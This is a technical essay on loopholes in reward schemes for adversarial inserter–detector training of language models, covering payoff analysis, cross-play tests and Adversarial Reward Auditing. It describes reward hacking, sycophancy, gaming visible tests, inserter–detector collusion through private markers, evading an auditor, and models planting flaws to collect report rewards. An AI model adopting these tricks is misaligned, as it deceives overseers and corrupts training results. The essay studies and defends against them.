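The auditor's rewards offer a simpler explanation. It earned 1 for exposing a bug, lost 1 for an assertion that wrongly failed a correct program, lost 0.15 for one that missed a bug, and lost 2 for malformed output. Silence earned 0 when the program was wrong and 0.05 when it was right. Suppose 60 percent of programs are wrong, and the auditor's assertions expose 30 percent of the wrong ones and wrongly fail 20 percent of the right ones. An assertion then earns 0.037 on average, and silence earns 0.02.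 If one attempt in twenty is malformed, the average reward for attempting an assertion falls to −0.065, well below the average for silence. An auditor with weak testing skills could therefore learn to stay silent however many errors there were.

The second half of the model's argument, that weak checking removes deterrence, fits the run better. An undetected wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as abstaining, so when the auditor flagged nothing, guessing never earned it less than abstaining.

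Agarwal and colleagues address this by repeatedly changing the rewards and penalties. Before each of 80 rounds, a controller draws a random score for each of eight reward schemes and uses the scheme with the highest score. Each score is centred on the scheme's recent results, with more spread for schemes the controller has tried less. One scheme raises the auditor's reward for a catch to 1.7 and nearly halves the penalty for false alarms. Another imposes a penalty of 0.35 for silence about a wrong program.

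The share of wrong programs among all outputs on the held-out problems fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent with the controller. It ended between 59.8 and 62.2 percent with two fixed schemes and with a solver trained alone.

Most of the improvement seems to come from abstaining. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed 58 percent of them. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, 85.3 percent of the untrained model's outputs were wrong programs. Training reduced this to 56.8 percent, but the trained solver failed 85 percent of the problems when it had to attempt them all. It did abstain on problems it was likely to fail. When forced to attempt those, it failed 86 percent on the held-out set and 99 percent on LiveCodeBench.

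It is less clear that the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight schemes 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, so it did little more than rotate through them. Averaged over the schemes, the solver earned 0.17 for abstaining and 0.01 for an undetected wrong program. In the three runs without the controller, abstaining never earned more than an undetected wrong program. Comparing the controller with a fixed scheme that uses the average rewards, or with a random rotation, would show whether adapting the rewards helps, but Agarwal and colleagues report neither comparison.

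### Accepting work without evidence

A detector can also stop checking because its reward favors guessing. *PROVE* analyses a game in which two copies of a model each solve a task and then judge the other's work, over ten episodes. The rules allow an agent to accept the work only if it has received the other's complete log. The logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but in the restricted version each agent can send only about 1,000, so the only permitted verdict is to reject. The feedback, however, depends on whether the work was right, and it is right about 87 percent of the time. An agent that follows the rule is therefore repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

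Suppose the developer adds a penalty for the harm of accepting bad work. Accepting earns +1 if the work is right and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and +1. If the work is right with probability $p$, the averages are

$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } 1-2p.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $p(4+\lambda) - (2+\lambda)$, so accepting without evidence earns more when

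$$p > \frac{2+\lambda}{4+\lambda}.$$

This agrees with Proposition 2 in *PROVE* and is another form of the flagging threshold. Compared with accepting, rejecting sound work lowers the detector's reward by $c = 2$, and rejecting wrong work raises it by $g = 2+\lambda$, so rejecting raises the expected reward when the chance of an error is above $2/(4+\lambda)$.

Without a penalty, the threshold for accepting is one half. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the penalty at which accepting and rejecting earn the same, $(4p-2)/(1-p)$, which rises steeply as the agents get better at their tasks:

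| Work that is right | Penalty $\lambda$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

*PROVE* makes the training reward depend on the evidence instead. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, so rejecting is better regardless of $p$. An agent that rejects everything earns less than one that obtains the log and judges correctly. A program checks the messages against the original log, so the agents can't decide whether the evidence has arrived.

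Training a 27-billion-parameter model this way cut the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log from 65.0 to 1.0 percent. The agents still received the original feedback while they played. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent when both were untrained, so the change doesn't depend on the partner also being trained.

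The agents use the same weights to solve tasks and to judge work, and training them only to judge made them worse at solving. After four updates, they got 80.8 percent of their own tasks right, compared with 86.7 percent when they were also rewarded for solving them.

Once the log has arrived, the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right, so an agent that accepts the work without reading the log earns 0.74 on average if 87 percent of the work is right. The results suggest that this matters, since even where messages were long enough to carry the log, the trained agents accepted 15 of 28 pieces of defective work and the untrained ones 18 of 26, going by the published percentages. Most of the overall improvement in rejecting defective work came from the restricted version, where the agents learned to reject nearly everything.

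The defective work in *PROVE* consists of honest mistakes, not deliberately inserted errors. In the restricted version, the detector also can't see the evidence, whereas a detector in an error-insertion game can see the altered work.

The dependence on $p$ carries over. If 87 percent of work is right and a developer plants errors in 43 percent of it, just under half remains right, and blindly accepting work no longer earns more reward than blindly rejecting it, even without a harm penalty. But planting many more errors than that makes blind rejection worthwhile. A detector has a reason to examine the work only if doing so earns more reward than blindly accepting or rejecting it.

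## How to test a reward scheme for loopholes before and during training

Before training any model, a developer can find many of these loopholes by replacing both players with simple scripts and checking what each player earns in each pairing. A pairing is a warning sign if a detector that can't do the job earns its highest possible reward and the inserter can't gain by changing its behaviour.

1. List every payment to each player, including bonuses that other parts of the program add.
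2. Write inserter scripts for the known ways to cheat: plant nothing, plant a blatant error, plant an error with a fixed marker, and plant an error that no one could find.
3. Write detector scripts that reach a verdict without understanding the work.
4. Run every pairing through the real validity check and reward code. This exposes a dropped minus sign, which a calculation from the design document would miss.
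5. Correct the reward and run all the pairings again.

### A code-review game with a hidden flaw

Suppose a program charges 3 dollars for each started hour of parking, up to a daily maximum of 20 dollars. The inserter receives a correct edit to the fee function and may add a bug. The detector receives the edited code and a description that gives the hourly rate but not the daily maximum, then either flags the code or approves it. Hidden tests of both rules determine whether the code contains a valid error.

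The detector gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and half of its items are sound edits the inserter never touched. The inserter gets +1 for a bug the detector misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 for failing to insert a valid error. These rewards rank the inserter's outcomes correctly, but another part of the program gives the inserter a 1.5-point "clear example" bonus whenever the detector flags a valid bug, because the developer wants bugs that make good teaching material.

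The four inserter scripts do the following:

- **No error:** rename a variable.
- **Blatant error:** make the function crash on every call.
- **Marked error:** charge for completed hours instead of started ones, and always add the comment "checked", which sound edits never contain.
- **Unfindable error:** raise the daily maximum to 22 dollars, which contradicts nothing the detector can see.

One detector script always flags the code, another never does, and a third flags only code with the "checked" comment. These three respond the same way to a blatant error and an unfindable one, so a fourth script runs the code and flags it only if it crashes. Each cell gives the inserter's average reward, then the detector's.

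| Inserter | Always flag | Never flag | Read the marker | Flag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | −1 / −1 | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 |
| Blatant error | 1.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | **1.5 / 1** |
| Marked error | 1.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | **1.5 / 1** | 1 / 0 |
| Unfindable error | 1.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The flaw is in the cell for the marked error and the marker-reading detector, where both players get their maximum reward although this detector can't tell a started hour from a completed one. The inserter would lose half a point by dropping the marker, and the detector would lose a full point by switching to any other script. The blatant error and the crash detector form a second equilibrium of the same kind.

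### Removing the bonus uncovers another flaw

Without the bonus, a caught bug earns the inserter 0:

| Inserter | Always flag | Never flag | Read the marker | Flag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | −1 / −1 | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 |
| Blatant error | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Marked error | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Unfindable error | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | **1 / 0** |

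The inserter now gains a point by dropping the marker when the detector reads it. But the unfindable error earns at least as much as any other choice in every column, so an inserter that finds this option has no reason to switch. No detector can average more than 0 against this error.

One remedy is to give the same code and description to a stronger reviewer, which must name a length of stay for which the fee is wrong and give the right fee. If it fails on every attempt, the program discards the bug and gives the inserter a reward of −1. The row for unfindable bugs then has the same rewards as the row for no error.

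After both corrections, none of the four inserter scripts is safe against every detector. The inserter does better with an unmarked version of the rounding bug, which earns 1 against every detector script except the one that always flags. A detector can catch that bug without raising false alarms only by working out the fee, which is what the developer wants it to learn.

The matrix covers only the tricks the developer thought of. It also assumes every attempt succeeds, so the developer should repeat the calculation with lower success rates for the subtle errors. Sampling a few thousand insertions from the untrained model and reading those with the highest rewards may reveal tricks the developer missed.

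### Pairing players from separate runs

A developer can't script every possible private signal. But the choice of signal is arbitrary, so separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same one. If a detector catches its own inserter's errors but misses those of an inserter from another run, it has probably learned a signal.

This test is called cross-play and comes from research on cooperative games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and get a point if they pick the same one. Players who train together can settle on any lever and score every time, but players who trained separately match only a tenth of the time. If one lever gives 0.9 points instead of 1, players who trained separately should both choose it, because it is the only one that differs from the others.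 Ordinary joint training never teaches players to choose that lever, because they score more by agreeing on any other.

They then tested agents on Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must exchange hints. They trained 12 agents with each method, using different random seeds and network designs. With one standard method, agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

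Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the gap as the average score with the training partner minus the average score across runs. For an error-insertion game, the same calculation can use catch rates. Let $c_{ij}$ be the catch rate of run $j$'s detector on run $i$'s valid errors. With $n$ runs,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}.$$

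If three detectors each catch 98 percent of their own inserter's errors and 12 percent of the other inserters' errors, the gap is 86 points. With properly opposed payments, the gap should be near zero or negative, because each inserter has trained to evade its own detector. A large positive gap is therefore more suspicious here than in a cooperative game, where some shared habits are normal. The developer should also compare false alarms, since a detector that flags everything also has a gap of zero.

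Cross-play can't show that an inserter is planting blatant errors, because every detector catches them. It can also miss a signal that several runs share. Language-model players usually start from the same pretrained weights, so a habit of the pretrained model could lead every run to the same signal. Different random seeds may not prevent this.

The evidence on pairing agents across seeds is encouraging but comes from a different setting. Wolski and colleagues varied details of the training program as well as the seed, and kept 11 versions that played well enough. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so pairing across seeds was about as hard a test as pairing across versions. They tested one game and one training method, with small networks that didn't start from a shared language model. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination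 Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) notes that pairing runs of a single method doesn't show how well agents play with partners trained by another method. A developer with the resources should include an inserter built on a different base model.

Averages over all pairs can also mislead, because one bad run appears in many pairs. In one version that Wolski and colleagues trained, three of eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. To estimate error, they used each seed in only one pairing per version, which keeps the results independent.

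Hu and colleagues also changed the training to prevent private conventions. Their method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours separately for each player, so a convention tied to one colour stops working. It raised the average score between players from different runs from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the score with training partners. Adding a second task, predicting whether a card is playable, raised the score between players from different runs to 22.07.

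A code-review game could do something similar by removing comments and standardising variable names before the detector sees the code. This would remove the "checked" marker but not a marker in the program's logic, such as a needless addition of zero. Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem in Hanabi, where relabelling the colours did not remove one agent's convention of using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

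### Natural errors and the highest-paid samples

A developer can check whether the detector is learning anything useful by testing it on natural errors, which people or models made by accident, and keeping those errors out of training. The table shows the results to expect from different kinds of inserted errors.

| The inserter's errors | Catch rate in its own run | Catch rate across runs | Catch rate on natural errors |
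|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | High | High | Barely changes |
| Marked | High | Low | Barely changes or falls |
| Unfindable | Low | Low | Barely changes |
| Subtle but findable | Moderate | Moderate or higher | Rises |

An inserter that plants no valid errors doesn't appear in the table because there are none to catch. Instead, the share of its changes that pass the validity check falls.

Natural errors are a good test because no inserter chose them, but the test set can include only errors that someone has found. A detector could therefore get better at catching familiar mistakes while still missing the ones people overlook. Small test sets are also imprecise. With 100 errors and a catch rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about ten percentage points either way. And if a developer keeps choosing the version of the detector that scores best on the set, the score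 gradually stops being an independent check.

Reading samples can explain why the numbers look wrong. The developer should start with the samples that earned the inserter the most reward, since training makes those more common. *Hallucination Self-Play* used sample reading to confirm that an inserter with a perfect reward was writing true answers.

Ten samples are enough to find a trick that most samples use, but not one that is just starting. If a tenth of the highest-reward samples use a trick, a reader who draws ten of them will miss it 35 percent of the time, and one who draws fifty will miss it 0.5 percent of the time. The reader also needs sound work for comparison, because a private signal may look innocent in every sample. For example, a comment that says "checked" looks ordinary until the reader notices that sound edits never have one.

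Some exploits are hard to detect by reading the response. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 good responses with 500 that exploited flaws in a reward model, a model that scores responses according to human preferences. All 1,000 had high rewards. Judging from the text alone, GPT-4 gave the good responses an average score of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The averages differ clearly, but GPT-4 could still misjudge many individual responses.

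### Which bonuses are harmless

The "clear example" bonus in the parking game is an example of reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Such rewards can change what the model learns to do. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in loops instead, because it collected the extra reward on every lap.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this. The developer gives every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which works like height on a hill. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

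$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the model gets paid for going uphill and pays the same amount back for going down, so a loop earns nothing.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means for tasks that end. If an attempt visits the states $s_0, \dots, s_N$ and would normally earn $U$, the extra rewards along the way cancel and leave a total of

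$$U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't matter because the model can't change where it starts. But the final potential depends on what the model does, so it has to be zero, or at least the same for every ending when there is no discounting. Grześ gives an example where one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless later rewards are heavily discounted, the model will prefer the ending with no reward.

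With several players, the shaping shouldn't create or remove Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based rewards preserve the equilibria if all players share one potential. Lu and colleagues, also in 2011, extended the result to players with different potentials and showed that no other form of shaping preserves the equilibria in every game. Grześ adds that the final potential matters here too. In his example, two players can reach endings worth 10, 9 or −10. Neither player would normally settle for −10, but giving that ending a large enough potential creates a new equilibrium there.

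A bonus for being caught has the same effect. The round ends with the detector's verdict, so the bonus amounts to a potential of 1.5 for one ending and zero for the others. The program could make it harmless only by taking the 1.5 points back before the round ended or by adding them to every outcome. Because the bonus is larger than the one-point difference between a missed bug and a caught one, the player earns more for a caught bug. A bonus of 0.9 would keep the reward for a missed bug higher but could still favour blatant errors.

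Potential-based shaping is harmless, but it may not help much in these games either. Many of the training programs give one reward for a complete output and compare outputs that have the same starting point. The shaping shifts all of those rewards by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the advantages don't change. It can speed up learning only if the program gives credit to individual steps.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

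Scripts and manual checks work only if a person suspects the right trick. Adversarial Reward Auditing (Beigi et al., February 2026) trains one model, the Hacker, to search for flaws in a reward and another, the Auditor, to recognise when a response exploits them. The Hacker writes responses to ordinary prompts. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The reward model stays frozen.

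The Hacker's reward is $R + 0.5 \log A$, where $R$ is the reward model's score, so it gets a higher reward for evading the Auditor than for being caught. It is also penalised for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The Auditor learns from responses that people preferred, as good examples, and from suspicious Hacker responses. A response is suspicious if it scores above the preferred response while its activations point away from the usual difference between good and bad answers.

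To keep the players evenly matched, the program first updates the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates. Later, it updates the Auditor only while the Hacker is evading it. It also stores up to 1,000 earlier exploits that the Auditor found hard to recognise, so the Auditor doesn't forget them.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model on the reward $R \times A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now set between 2 and 3 and controls how strongly suspicion reduces the reward. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model. An answer is sycophantic if the model gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees, and a programming task is gamed if the model exploits the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

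| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Gamed programming tasks | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

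Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses produced much of the improvement, so the Hacker is useful even without the Auditor. Using the Auditor during training still improved results more, which is evidence for keeping a detector in place.

When the researchers gave the Hacker the second-stage reward, $R \times A^\gamma$, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Good responses also score highly with the reward model and pass the Auditor, so the Hacker shifted towards writing those. The same problem arises when an error inserter is rewarded without inserting an error. The Hacker's original reward only reduces the problem, because it doesn't include a validity check either.

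The Auditor's accuracy is harder to judge. In training, all the good examples come from the preference dataset and all the exploits come from the Hacker, so the Auditor could partly be learning to recognise where a response came from. The second stage is some evidence against this, because one model writes all the responses in that stage and the Auditor still reduced exploitation without making the model less helpful.

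The published accuracy figures also can't all come from the same test. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor misclassified 6.8 percent of one group and 8.6 percent of the other. Error rates that low imply an AUC (the chance that the Auditor ranks a random good response above a random exploit) of at least 0.85, but the reported AUC is 0.82. The error rates cover only high-reward responses, which may be easier to separate.

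Beigi and colleagues' method needs access to the reward model's activations, and they acknowledge that it can't correct flaws in the human preferences themselves. Most error-insertion games compute rewards with tests and fixed rules, so there are no reward-model activations for an Auditor to read. An Auditor trained on other kinds of exploits might not help much anyway. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but reached only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two tasks was programming. A developer could still use the Hacker's approach by freezing the detector, training an inserter against it for a while, and reading what the inserter produces.

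### Paying models to report flaws

A 2026 proposal would reward a model for reporting flaws in its own training environment. The model attempts a task and sees its score. If the score is higher than the work deserves, the model can withdraw the work and explain the flaw instead. A valid report earns more than the flawed score would have, and an invalid one is penalized. The developers then repair the environment. The proposal includes no experiment.

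The reports need a validity check, because a model that judges them could be fooled. One suggestion is to give a report's instructions to a weaker model and see whether its reward rises sharply on a random set of tasks. If the report includes a fix, the same test can show whether the trick still works with the fix in place.

A model that can create flaws as well as report them may be rewarded for creating them, like the people in Hanoi who bred rats for the bounty. Let $h$ be the reward for honest work, $x$ the reward for exploiting a flaw, and $r$ the reward for reporting it. The proposal needs $r > x$, or the model would exploit the flaw without reporting it. An exploit usually earns at least as much as honest work ($x \ge h$), so any $r$ above $x$ is also above $h$. A model that can plant a flaw and then report it therefore earns more than one that does the task properly.

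An inserter is in a good position to create a loophole and then report it. In Self-play SWE-RL, it writes the test parser, so it could put a mistake there. The developers would receive a steady supply of valid reports, and each repair would seem to make the environment safer.

One safeguard is to reward the model only for flaws that also work in a copy of the environment without the model's changes, and only once for each flaw. Another, from a refined version of the proposal, is to ask for the report after the task has ended and reinforce only the report's text, so that training doesn't directly reward the earlier steps that created the flaw. Under this version, the developer also shouldn't penalise the original attempt because of the report, since that would give the model a reason to hide what it did.

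The clean copy works only if the model had no part in writing it. If developers use earlier versions of the same model to build training environments, a flaw in the clean copy may also have come from the model.
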